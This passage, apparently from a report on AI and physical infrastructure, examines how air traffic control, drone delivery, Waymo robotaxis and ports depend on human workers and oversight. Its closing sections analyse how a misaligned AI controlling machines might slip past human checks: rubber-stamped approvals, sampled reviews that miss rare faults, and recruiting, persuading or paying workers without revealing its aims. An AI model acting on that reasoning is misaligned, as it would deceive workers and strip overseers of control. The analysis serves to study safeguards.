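The November stop was only the second nationwide one since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the longest, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The other was in January 2023, when the FAA lost the computer system that sends pilots safety notices about things like closed runways and broken lights.

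Blaze Media's *Flights nationwide grounded due to FAA system outage* reported an early count of more than 4,600 delays and 567 cancellations, and the final total was probably higher. Losing the notice system stopped departures because pilots need to know what has changed before they set off, even though the system doesn't track or direct aircraft.

Smaller failures can also disrupt flights far away. Aerocorner describes an equipment failure at one en-route centre in the Midwest. Controllers for airspace as far away as Los Angeles, New York and Atlanta held or diverted flights bound for the centre's airspace, as did several Canadian airports. More than 1,000 flights were grounded that day, though storms in the Northeast caused some of the disruption. PBS News' *Air traffic control calamity disrupts hundreds of U.S. flights* (2026) reported that another air traffic control failure disrupted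 hundreds of flights on 21 September 2026.

The number of flights affected is a poor measure of how serious a fault is, because it also depends on the time of day, the weather and how cautious the managers are. An agency that stopped flights less readily would have fewer affected flights but might be more dangerous.

Air traffic control recovers from a failure faster than a port does. The FAA restarted departures within five hours in November, while Nagoya's terminals took about 60 hours to restart. A port has to locate its containers first, but air traffic control has no airborne aircraft to track once they have all landed.

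### What SMART does

The FAA started using an AI planning system called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) in September 2026. It combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, according to General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026). SMART uses the data to predict where air traffic will be too heavy, and specialists use its predictions to recommend changes.

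Suppose SMART predicts that too many flights will cross the same airspace at five o'clock. It might suggest that one flight leave ten minutes later and another take a slightly different route. If the airlines and the FAA agree, the controllers on duty at five will have less to do.

The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the system a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems, and states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart. After the November ground stop, the FAA said SMART had nothing to do with the failure and "does not feed the air traffic control system".

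That statement is probably accurate about the radar and radio that controllers use from minute to minute. But SMART is meant to affect which flights arrive in a controller's airspace, and when. In that sense it is like Eluna, Amazon's system for advising warehouse managers.

The early results are good but small. According to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026), a September trial in the Washington area rerouted 180 flights, saving each about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, or about 30 hours of flying in total. The trial rerouted about a twentieth as many flights as were in the air when the November stop began.

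FAA specialists check SMART's recommendations, and controllers make the final decisions. The FAA could remove some of these checks by changing its software and procedures, but controllers and pilots would still handle the resulting traffic. If SMART produced a bad plan, they would see unusually heavy or awkward traffic and keep the aircraft apart, so the most likely result would be many delays.

The checks could also weaken while procedures still require them, because a specialist who has accepted hundreds of sensible recommendations may review the next one less carefully.

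### Who wants to slow it down

In September, Duffy said that AI would enter the airspace gradually and remain under human oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). By mid-November the FAA was already extending SMART to all 22 en-route centres. That is fast for aviation, but SMART is a much smaller change than one-pilot cruising because it doesn't remove anyone from the controls.

Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* reports that some members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART around Washington and publish details of its testing, training and oversight. At the December hearing on the ground stop, Hank Johnson, a Democratic congressman from Georgia, worried that the government was beginning to "confuse speed with progress".

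Other critics argue that the $875 million SMART project won't solve the bigger problems with air traffic control, according to Rose (2026) in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. Rose's report appeared on 21 September, the same day as the failure that disrupted hundreds of flights. Better planning can reduce congestion but doesn't repair faulty radio equipment.

The controllers' union is open to new technology. In April, Daniels called it a "force multiplier" and said that if it handled more of the routine work, controllers could handle more of the critical work, according to APR's *'We can do better,' FAA head says* (2026). The union objects to SMART because the FAA didn't consult it on the system's design, testing or introduction. Leaving controllers out of the testing seems unwise, because they are the most likely to notice when a recommendation makes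 no sense.

### Fewer controllers

The FAA doesn't plan to replace controllers with AI, but it expects automation to reduce the number of controllers it needs. Two of the companies that competed to build its new planning software told POLITICO that the software would not take over the second-by-second decisions that keep aircraft safe (*AI in the sky*, 2026).

In May 2026 the FAA published a workforce plan that lowered its target from 14,633 fully trained controllers to 12,563, a cut of about 14%. The reasons included better scheduling, better equipment and more automation, according to AvBrief's *FAA Says It Can Cut 2,000 Controller Positions From ‘Full Staffing’ Level*. At the time, the agency had about 11,000 fully certified controllers, which left it about 3,600 short of the old target but only about 1,500 short of the new one, so changing the target removed more than half of the shortage.

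FAA (2026) says the plan, which also includes more hiring, will "erase the longstanding staffing shortage". According to the aviation magazine Flying, NATCA had no part in writing the plan and believes the staffing model relies on faulty research. The FAA could be right that some controllers spend their time inefficiently, but it would still be risky to count on savings from automation before the automation has been shown to work.

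A staffing target set for ordinary days may also be too low for bad ones. On 13 November, controllers landed 3,500 aircraft using unreliable equipment, and in those few hours their skill mattered more than any planning software. If automation lets the FAA manage with fewer controllers, fewer will be available when the automation fails. Controllers who do less routine work may also get less practice.

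The hand-over argument also applies to the FAA, because a public agency can be under nearly as much pressure to hand work to software as a company is. No competitor will take the FAA's business if it automates too slowly, but its airspace is crowded and it is short of people. The FAA warns in its fact sheet that planning "the way we always have will not keep up", and Bedford told the House committee that a flight from Atlanta to New York takes almost 40 minutes longer than it did 20 years ago.

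### New equipment and a shared picture

Congress gave the FAA $12.5 billion in 2025 to modernise air traffic control. According to Quartz (2026), the money has paid for new wiring, better radio sites, systems that track aircraft on the ground, and electronic replacements for the paper strips that tower controllers use to track flights. After the ground stop, Duffy raised his request for additional funding to $50 billion. Several important members of Congress doubt that the FAA will get all of it.

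The case for new equipment is strong, because old equipment breaks more often and the people who know how to repair it retire. The FAA blamed the November failure on its older network, and said none of the towers it had upgraded with the 2025 money went down.

But the failure also began while a contractor was installing something new. The FAA's explanation and its critics' complaints can both be true, because the riskiest time may be the changeover, when old and new equipment have to work together. Ports have the same problem when they automate while still serving ships. Duffy did not say in Hurt's newspaper how long the changeover will last, but he had said in April that with new software it would take time to "develop it, deploy it, debug it, train on it".

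By mid-November, fibre cables had replaced copper wires in about 70% of the system.

In June 2026, the FAA awarded a contract to Air Space Intelligence, a software company that is building both SMART and the new main system for the Command Center. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the two systems will put all the critical data on one platform. Staff now often have to consult many screens and spreadsheets. Command Center managers will use the new main system to adjust schedules and routes across the country.

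This gives the Command Center better information and makes its existing national authority easier to use. Like the platforms that coordinate different makes of warehouse robot, it also removes some of the friction of working across separate systems. Separate systems are slow and annoying to use, but people who compare them may notice that one is wrong.

Airlines will use the same data as the FAA. The two now often plan with different data, which causes delays when their plans don't match. Air Space Intelligence says that major airlines already use its technology. If an airline and the FAA both rely on one supplier's forecasts, they will agree more often, even when the forecasts are wrong.

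Modernisation could therefore make failures rarer but some of them larger. Their size would depend on what backups the FAA keeps. If SMART failed tomorrow, the older systems it works alongside would still be in place. The new Command Center system will be harder to do without because it is meant to be the centre's core system.

### The five questions, answered for air traffic control

1. How much of the work do machines do? They collect and display nearly all the information, and they are taking on more of the planning. Controllers still give the instructions, and pilots carry them out.

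2. How many machines does one control point direct? Directly, none. Indirectly, an en-route centre influences every flight above several states, and the Command Center can affect flights across the whole country. That is the widest reach of any system described so far, though it stops at the edge of the airspace the FAA manages.

3. What can those machines physically do? Radar and radios can't lift or carry anything, so air traffic control offers no useful work of its own. A serious mistake could contribute to a collision that kills hundreds of people, but controllers, pilots and the warning equipment on each aircraft would all have a chance to prevent it. The greatest leverage is in a stoppage.

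4. Which steps need a person? Controllers have to separate aircraft and pilots have to follow the instructions. Specialists also check SMART's recommendations, which is the easiest of these steps to remove. Behind all of them are the technicians who keep the equipment working, and the November failure showed how much depends on their doing it well.

5. How fast can people stop the system, or carry on by hand? They can stop departures across the country almost at once. With part of the equipment still working, controllers could bring every aircraft down safely, but the FAA did not think it safe to let more take off. The manual fallback is good enough to end the day's flying without an accident, and not good enough to keep the airlines on schedule.

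## Delivery drones and driverless cars

A delivery drone or driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take over if its software goes wrong, as an airline pilot can by switching off the autopilot and flying by hand. It also travels over or among the public, while a warehouse can keep its robots on a floor that few people enter. The companies that run these fleets depend on the machines' own software and on staff who watch or advise from a distance.

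### How a drone delivers a parcel

Suppose a pharmacy sends a customer some medicine by drone. After a worker packs the medicine, someone has to load it onto the drone at a launch site. The drone then flies itself to the customer's home, sets the package down or lowers it on a cable without anyone having to meet it, and returns to recharge.

The employee responsible for the flight usually can't see the drone for most of the trip. The FAA has allowed these "beyond visual line of sight" (BVLOS) flights through waivers and exemptions, and in August 2025 it proposed a general rule for them, known as Part 108. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes the staff that larger operators would need. A flight coordinator would oversee the drones and intervene if a flight became unsafe, and an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security. Neither would need a pilot's certificate.

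According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), coordinators would give drones high-level commands through an automated system, and industry groups objected that this effectively rules out control by a human pilot. The FAA's approach has some logic, since the software could easily fly better than a person steering through a video link, and a short list of commands leaves less room for mistakes. But if the software failed, the coordinator would still have to act through it.

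The proposal doesn't set a single limit on how many drones a person may oversee. Pilot Institute, a training company, explains that a coordinator can monitor several at once. In *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, the trade publication Autonomy Global complains that parts of the proposal would limit each supervisor to one drone, even though some organisations already run hundreds under waivers, with central oversight. The FAA would consider requests to fly multiple drones case by case.

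### Who answers for the fleet

The proposed rule would make the operating company, rather than an individual, primarily responsible for safety. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) describes two kinds of approval. A permit would let a delivery company operate up to 100 active drones, each weighing up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms), over all but the most densely populated areas. A company that wanted more drones, heavier ones or flights over city centres would need a certificate, and the FAA would supervise it more closely.

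Companies would have to protect their buildings, networks and data from unauthorised access, and to report any security breach that made them lose control of a drone. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, would vet coordinators and supervisors, in some cases by checking their fingerprints against criminal records.

These measures target intruders and untrustworthy employees. They would do less to stop an AI that the company had chosen to replace the coordinator. Such an AI would have authorised access and no criminal record to check, so the FAA would need to test the AI itself.

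Drones also have to avoid each other and other aircraft. A company could run its own traffic data service or hire another company to provide one. If many fleets hired the same provider, they could all lose the service at once, much as Nagoya's terminals did when their shared system failed. The FAA would approve these services and require companies to report failures.

The drones would give way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position, but in some areas, aircraft that don't broadcast would have to give way to the drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA asked for more comments on this part in January 2026 and that GAO later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

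On 3 December 2026, the FAA's final rule was still under White House review, where it had been since July. Congress had given the agency until 7 December to issue it. The FAA had already published the proposal almost a year late and missed an April 2026 deadline for the final version, so companies still fly under the older system of individual permissions.

### Two and a half million deliveries

Zipline, an American drone delivery company, had made 2.5 million deliveries by July 2026, according to *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic* (Popa, 2026). Its competitors include Amazon and Wing, which has the same parent company as Waymo.

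Zipline and Uber are aiming for a million drone deliveries a day, according to Chen's *Uber aims for 1 million daily drone deliveries with Zipline partnership* (2026). At that rate, Zipline would match all its deliveries up to July in two and a half days. Investors seem to find the plan credible. In November, the STAT Trade Times' *Zipline raises $1.5bn to expand US drone delivery network* (2026) reported that the company had raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $21.5 billion, partly to expand its fleet.

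If each drone made 25 trips a day, a million deliveries a day would take 40,000 drones. A company could hardly employ one supervisor per drone and still deliver food at a reasonable price, so the plan probably depends on each person overseeing many drones. It would also need workers or new machines to load a million packages a day.

Even a large drone fleet can't carry much at once. One hundred drones at the permit's weight limit would weigh about 2.5 tonnes, including their frames and batteries. One of HHLA's new quay cranes can lift 32 times as much. The packaging machines at Amazon's Washington warehouse can handle roughly a million packages a day.

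### What remote staff can do to a Waymo

Driverless taxis already operate on a larger scale than delivery drones. Waymo has published more about its remote staff than most companies have, much of it in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, whose office released the letter along with replies from other companies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, its software sends a request to the company's remote assistance agents. The next available agent replies with information or advice, such as whether the car is clean or how to get around an obstacle. The agents don't watch the cars as they drive. The exchange usually takes seconds, and most of the time the software has resolved the ambiguity itself before the agent answers. The software stays in control of the car throughout and can reject the advice.

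Waymo's remote agents can't steer, accelerate or brake its cars. Specially trained staff can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road, but as of February, Waymo had used it only in training. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time and more than 3,000 cars, or at least 43 cars per agent. This figure is rough because Waymo keeps its exact ratio confidential and the number of cars on the road changes during the day. An agent sees a car only when the car requests help, so each agent is not supervising 43 cars at once. This makes the agents closer to a help desk than to humans on the loop, and they are humans in the loop only when a car waits for their reply.

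The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and can help cars in any of Waymo's cities. That reach is unusually wide, but the agents' weak tools limit what they could do with it.

The car's ability to refuse bad advice is an important protection, but it has failed at least once. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The software checks whether a suggested path is safe, but it may still rely on the agent to describe the situation. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and none would give a figure, so outsiders can't tell how well the cars would manage alone.

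### When the lights went out in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars also sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some stopped in the road to wait.

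Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. It attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't say how much the network problems contributed.

According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three cars got in the way of the emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters' way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and emergency workers moved at least two of them.

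SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled during the December power outage in San Francisco. That seems too high, since Waymo had only about twice that many nationwide two months later. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could have stopped several times, so the number of cars that stalled may be lower.

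Waymo eventually suspended its service and directed the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves. This shows that the company can give one order to every car in a city. Untangling a jam is harder, because it requires moving particular cars in a particular order. An article from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that this is difficult to fix if the software and remote staff treat each car separately. Amazon's warehouse software has an easier job because it can plan for every robot on the floor, while Waymo's cars share the road with buses, fire engines and other traffic the company doesn't control.

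Waymo has since changed its software so that its cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. At a city hearing in March 2026, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said the company can now send information to the whole fleet during a regional power cut, so cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

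This is a small, well-documented example of the hand-over that Christiano and the MIRI author expect. Waymo had too few people to keep up with a safety check on a bad day, and it responded by letting the software decide more often. That was probably the right decision, since the backlog had delayed an ambulance. But even sensible changes like this can leave people with fewer decisions to make.

### Taking cars off the freeway

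On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's freeway driving on 11 November, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere else.

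California could restrict Waymo only within the state, but Waymo chose to extend the restriction to Phoenix, Miami and Austin. One company thus stopped its entire fleet from driving on freeways within about a week. However, Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

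Waymo can restrict its cars remotely, whereas Airbus needed someone to visit each A320 to change its software. This makes Waymo's fleet the closest match yet to Vermeer and colleagues' warning about software updates. Remote control also lets people very quickly bar a machine from doing something dangerous, provided that its software applies the restriction.

Withdrawing permission was easier than fixing the fault. Waymo had already paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 after similar incidents, made changes and gradually brought the rides back from late July. Central control let the company apply its correction to every car, but according to California's regulators, the cars kept entering construction zones.

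The incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and Waymo's overall safety record is good. By its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that the software keeps changing, so past results may not reflect how safe the current cars are. The average is also weak evidence about the risk that an update could give every car the same fault at once, a risk that human drivers don't pose.

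### Back to the depot

Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week in early 2026. Its fleet of about 3,000 electric cars averaged roughly 190 miles a day each, so the cars needed frequent charging. If they stopped returning to their depots, they would probably run out of charge within a day or two. Drones have even less energy to spare because they also use it to stay in the air.

Many people work at the depots. In its letter to Markey, Waymo lists mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, specialists who get cars ready for passengers, and security guards, and says the 70 remote agents are a small part of the workforce that supports the fleet. Passengers leave things behind and make a mess, and the cars need people to clear it up.

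As with warehouse robots, this dependence on people limits what the fleet could do over weeks more than what it could do in an hour, because a car with a full battery can travel a long way before it needs human help.

### The five questions, answered for drones and driverless cars

1. How much of the work do machines do? They do nearly all the driving or flying. Around each trip, people load the packages, clean the cars and deal with breakdowns.

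2. How many machines does one control point direct? Waymo can restrict or instruct thousands of cars across several states, which is wider reach than any port or warehouse system described so far. The proposed US rule would let a drone company with a permit run 100 aircraft, and one with a certificate could run more. In both cases, most central commands are simple ones, and the software on board works out how to carry them out.

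3. What can those machines physically do? A car can kill someone, and it drives where people walk. A 55-pound drone could also cause a serious injury, since the proposed speed limit is about 100 mph. As for useful work, the cars can carry people and a boot full of goods, and the drones can carry a small package over traffic. Neither can load itself, change a tyre or replace a battery that has worn out.

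4. Which steps need a person? Loading, cleaning, repairs and retrieving stuck vehicles all do. Giving advice to a car is easier to automate, and Waymo has already reduced the need for it at dark traffic lights.

5. How fast can people stop the system, or carry on by hand? A company or regulator can order a stop within minutes or days, but the vehicle needs somewhere safe to go. A warehouse robot that halts is out of the way of the public, while a car that halts at a junction may be in front of an ambulance. Carrying on is easy for now, because a passenger can call a taxi with a driver and a shop can send a van. That fallback will last only as long as enough people still drive for a living.

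## Do required humans and everyday friction hold machines back?

All of these systems still need people, but not always for the same reason. A ship can't safely leave port until lashers have secured its containers. A warehouse supervisor can stop a robot, but the robot keeps running without the supervisor doing anything. A worn part can also stop a crane for an afternoon, though nobody planned that delay as a check on the software.

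A misaligned AI in control of machines would run into all of these obstacles. Some would slow it far more than others, and some would disappear sooner as companies automate.

### Acting, objecting and getting in the way

Work that requires a person gives the most direct protection, because it stops without them. This is true even if a lasher, who secures containers aboard ships, doesn't understand the terminal's software or suspect it of anything. The protection ends when a company buys a machine that can do the job. It can also fail while the worker is still there, because a lasher will secure an ordinary-looking container whatever the reason for shipping it.

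A person with the authority to object can stop a machine only if they notice that something is wrong, understand it in time and have a way to intervene. Airline pilots can often do all three, which is part of the case for the two-pilot rule. Under the proposed US drone rule, by contrast, coordinators would intervene through an automated system. Oversight can fail without anyone noticing, because a person can stay at the desk and keep giving the required approvals while those approvals gradually stop being much of a check.

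Everyday friction protects operations by accident, as it did in Durban, where incompatible systems kept one terminal working when Transnet's terminals stopped. Nobody thinks of this friction as a safeguard, so nobody defends it when a company finds a cheaper way to work. Equipment that is awkward for an AI to direct will also be awkward for engineers trying to remove the AI and for staff trying to carry on by hand.

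### What the dockworkers' contract forbids

The strictest limits on port automation in the eastern United States come from the *Master Contract* between the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union, and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents the employers. The contract covers container and vehicle terminals from Maine to Texas. The two sides signed it on 11 March 2025, five months after the strike over pay and automation, and it expires on 30 September 2030.

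| Technology | Rule until the contract expires |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment | Forbidden |
| Remote-controlled quay cranes | Forbidden |
| Rail-mounted yard cranes already in use | Employers can keep them, with their existing staffing |
| New yard cranes | Allowed, even by remote control, if a union operator controls the container's movement when the crane serves ships and trucks |
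| Other new technology | Allowed once the two sides agree on staffing and job protections, or an arbitrator decides |
| Minor technology that doesn't change jobs or hours | Allowed if both chairs of a joint committee agree |

The contract defines "fully automated" narrowly, as "devoid of human interaction". Its rule for new yard cranes is more demanding, requiring at least one operator for each crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

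An employer must notify the union before buying new technology. The two sides then have 120 days to reach a local agreement. If they fail, a committee with three members from each side has 30 days to settle the dispute, and if it can't, the dispute must go to arbitration within another 30. The arbitrator has 30 days after the hearings to decide. A contested change could therefore take seven months plus the hearings, and the employer would have to repeat the process for each terminal.

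An employer caught breaking the rules pays $10,000 a day. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union can withhold labour. The contract also reserves crane repairs and container tracking in the yard for union members, even when they do the tracking on a computer.

### Does protecting jobs also limit an AI?

The contract is the main limit on useful work without people. An AI that controlled all of a terminal's software would still need drivers in the quay cranes and mechanics to repair the cranes. HHLA plans to finish switching its Altenwerder quay cranes to remote control by 2030, the year the American ban expires.

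It also limits how many machines an employer can assign to each person. A remote operator with one yard crane is much more likely to notice a strange movement than someone responsible for ten.

The contract offers very little protection against a stoppage, because the drivers still depend on the terminal operating system. The drivers do help afterwards, when the port has to work by hand.

Another gap in the rules is that they sort technology mainly by its effect on jobs. Suppose a terminal wanted an AI to choose which crane handles each container, with every driver keeping the same job and hours. The employer could ask to treat the AI as minor technology, and the committee's chairs would have 15 days to respond. They might well ask hard questions, but the contract's test is whether the AI changes staffing, not whether anyone could take control back from it.

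The ban on full automation may also be weaker than it sounds, because a crane that works alone until the last few seconds is not "devoid of human interaction". During the negotiations, the union's executive vice president, Dennis Daggett, claimed that 95% of the work done by rail-mounted yard cranes was already fully automated, according to Recycling Today. He was arguing against the cranes, so the figure may be too high. But Maritime Professional's *US Unions and Employers Deadlocked Over Automation* also describes driverless yard cranes that remote workers take over only to lower containers onto trucks.

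On the Pacific coast, a different contract gives employers the right to introduce labour-saving machines, according to *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025) from the PMA, the employers' association. The eastern contract rules out terminals like one in Long Beach where automated trucks and cranes have replaced human operators, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. What an AI could take over in a port can therefore depend on what a union negotiated there.

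Even at ports with few restrictions, a small group of workers can have a lot of power. About 250 watchmen control the gates and guard cargo at Los Angeles and Long Beach, and make up roughly 2% of the workforce there. In November 2026 they were negotiating a new contract, and their employers warned that a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the two ports' cargo (MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026)). Workers could also deny a misaligned AI the use of a port by refusing to cooperate, but only by causing a stoppage themselves.

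### The employers' case

Employers argue that restrictions on technology would stop eastern ports from growing. Most of these ports have no spare land, so they can handle more cargo only by packing containers more tightly. USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume after installing rail-mounted yard cranes. The number of people working there each day rose from about 600 to nearly 1,200.

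The employers chose this example, and it supports the yard cranes that the final contract still allows, not the full automation it bans. If cargo and staff both doubled, the cranes saved land but hardly any labour. They could still make the terminal more dependent on its software, because a tightly packed yard is harder to work by hand.

Research on how automation affects jobs tends to reach conclusions that suit whoever paid for it. SupplyChainBrain describes two 2022 reports on West Coast ports. The employers' association commissioned one, which found that automation had not reduced dockworkers' opportunities. The other, written for the union, found that automating two terminals had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs.

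The employers have a reasonable point about cost, and they will try to bargain away any rule that makes a port more expensive or keeps it from growing. In 2030 the union could accept more automation in return for higher pay. Neither side would have a particular reason to consider how the change would affect control of the machines.

### A thousand approvals an hour

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 robot movements an hour, and a person has to approve each one. Working without a break, the approver has 3.6 seconds per movement, which is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to find out where the robot is and why it should move. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the company needs nine approvers working at once.

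It could instead ask one person to check a random sample properly. At 30 seconds each, that person could check 120 of the 1,000 movements in an hour, or 12%. If ten of the 1,000 were bad, the chance of finding at least one would be about 72% (1 − 0.88¹⁰). If only one were bad, the chance would be 12%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a fault that keeps happening but will probably miss a rare one, and the robot may already have moved by the time someone checks.

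Some writers call a person who sets the goals and reviews overall results a "human over the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this arrangement can cover far more decisions than having a person approve each one, but that the reviewer sees harm to individuals late.

The pace of the work largely determines which arrangement is possible. A quay crane driver has about two minutes for each container, but nobody could approve every turn of several thousand warehouse robots. A company that required this would soon have to drop the rule or stop using the robots.

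### How often people follow bad advice

Even with enough time, people don't reliably reject bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. A medical review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

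| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The AI was simulated, and hospitals probably wouldn't keep using a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases. The experiment is better evidence that early success can win people's trust than of how often doctors make such mistakes at work.

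*From model failure to system harm* reports a smaller effect in a larger study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they received biased AI advice. Image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this loss. This counts against Timothy B. Lee's hope that an intelligent system could explain its recommendations well enough for people to judge them, although a picture is a fairly limited explanation.

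Distrust doesn't always help either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement.

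Some people are too sceptical of AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with 1,592 members of the public. The public switched to an incorrect AI answer in only 9% of trials, and the cadets were even less susceptible. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. This scepticism is a weak safeguard, because a company has a reason to remove an approver who keeps blocking good decisions.

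Part of the difference may be that participants in the military academy study gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which making a judgement first also helped trainee teachers resist bad recommendations. A port or warehouse could use this method for a few important decisions, but it would be useless for decisions made in 3.6 seconds each.

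The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra work. If approving a crane's next move takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, a tired supervisor will probably approve some moves that should be rejected.

Some experiments have found that people in a hurry rely more on automation, and others that they rely on it less, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). But nobody can make a proper check in 3.6 seconds, whether or not haste makes people more trusting.

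None of these experiments involved cranes or robots. They mostly tested whether people would accept bad advice, but a human on the loop has to notice problems that the machine hasn't reported. The safety report says automation bias also causes people to miss such problems, in aviation and other fields.

### Authority on paper

In *SoK* (2026), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure such as energy, transport and healthcare. They concluded that in an incident, "nominal authority may not guarantee effective control". A person with the authority to overrule an AI can still fail to do so because they trust it too much, can't follow its reasoning or can't keep up with its speed.

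Their review covers 226 papers, reports and other records, 40 of which deal with who has effective control. The researchers had to use their own judgement to sort the records, and they warn that the number of sources on a topic doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Their main example, an electricity operator who accepts a bad recommendation under pressure, is hypothetical. The review is good support for the claim that formal authority can fail, but it can't show how often that happens at a port or an airline.

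The FAA's loose supervision of its contractor before the November 2026 ground stop is a real example without AI.

Thapa and colleagues recommend judging safeguards by the time between the start of unsafe behaviour and its containment. After an alarm goes off, someone still has to confirm that it is real, work out what it means, get a decision, carry it out and check that it worked. If all that took 15 minutes, a quay crane could make seven more moves and a pair of Symbotic's stacking arms could place 450 more boxes.

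People also need to be fit to take over. A pilot who has just woken may not be, and a remote supervisor who has spent hours watching uneventful screens might need time to understand what is happening.

The loss of manual skill, which worried the committee at Nagoya, develops more slowly. The dockworkers' contract unintentionally helps prevent it, because drivers who have to operate quay cranes every day will remember how.

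### Could an AI persuade or pay people?

If machines need people, an AI might recruit some. Barrett and colleagues note that an AI could gain control with human assistance. They also describe another researcher's idea of "control inversion", in which an AI comes to control the people who are meant to control it.

The evidence on persuasion is modest. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in their text and in their own views. Persuading a crane driver to endanger a colleague would take far more influence than the experiment showed.

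But an AI that already ran a company would seldom need that much persuasion. It could give people their usual instructions and pay their usual wages without telling them the ultimate purpose of the work. Needing human workers therefore protects least against the gradual hand-over that Christiano and the MIRI author expect.

Required humans are a stronger check when the AI wants something unusual. Suppose each person who sees a suspicious request has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is 99% with one person, about 37% with 100, and less than 1% with 500. The 1% figure is invented, and an AI could try to keep most people from seeing anything odd. Still, a plan that needs hundreds of knowing accomplices is much harder to keep secret than one that needs a single approver.

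Payment also works better on an individual than on a workforce. A corrupt supervisor might approve a bad order for money, but the dockworkers' contract covers ports from Maine to Texas, and its rules don't change because one operator has been careless or dishonest. An AI could offer the union a generous deal to relax those rules, but an ordinary employer could do the same, and it might be impossible to tell the two offers apart.

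### RAND's safeguards and their cost

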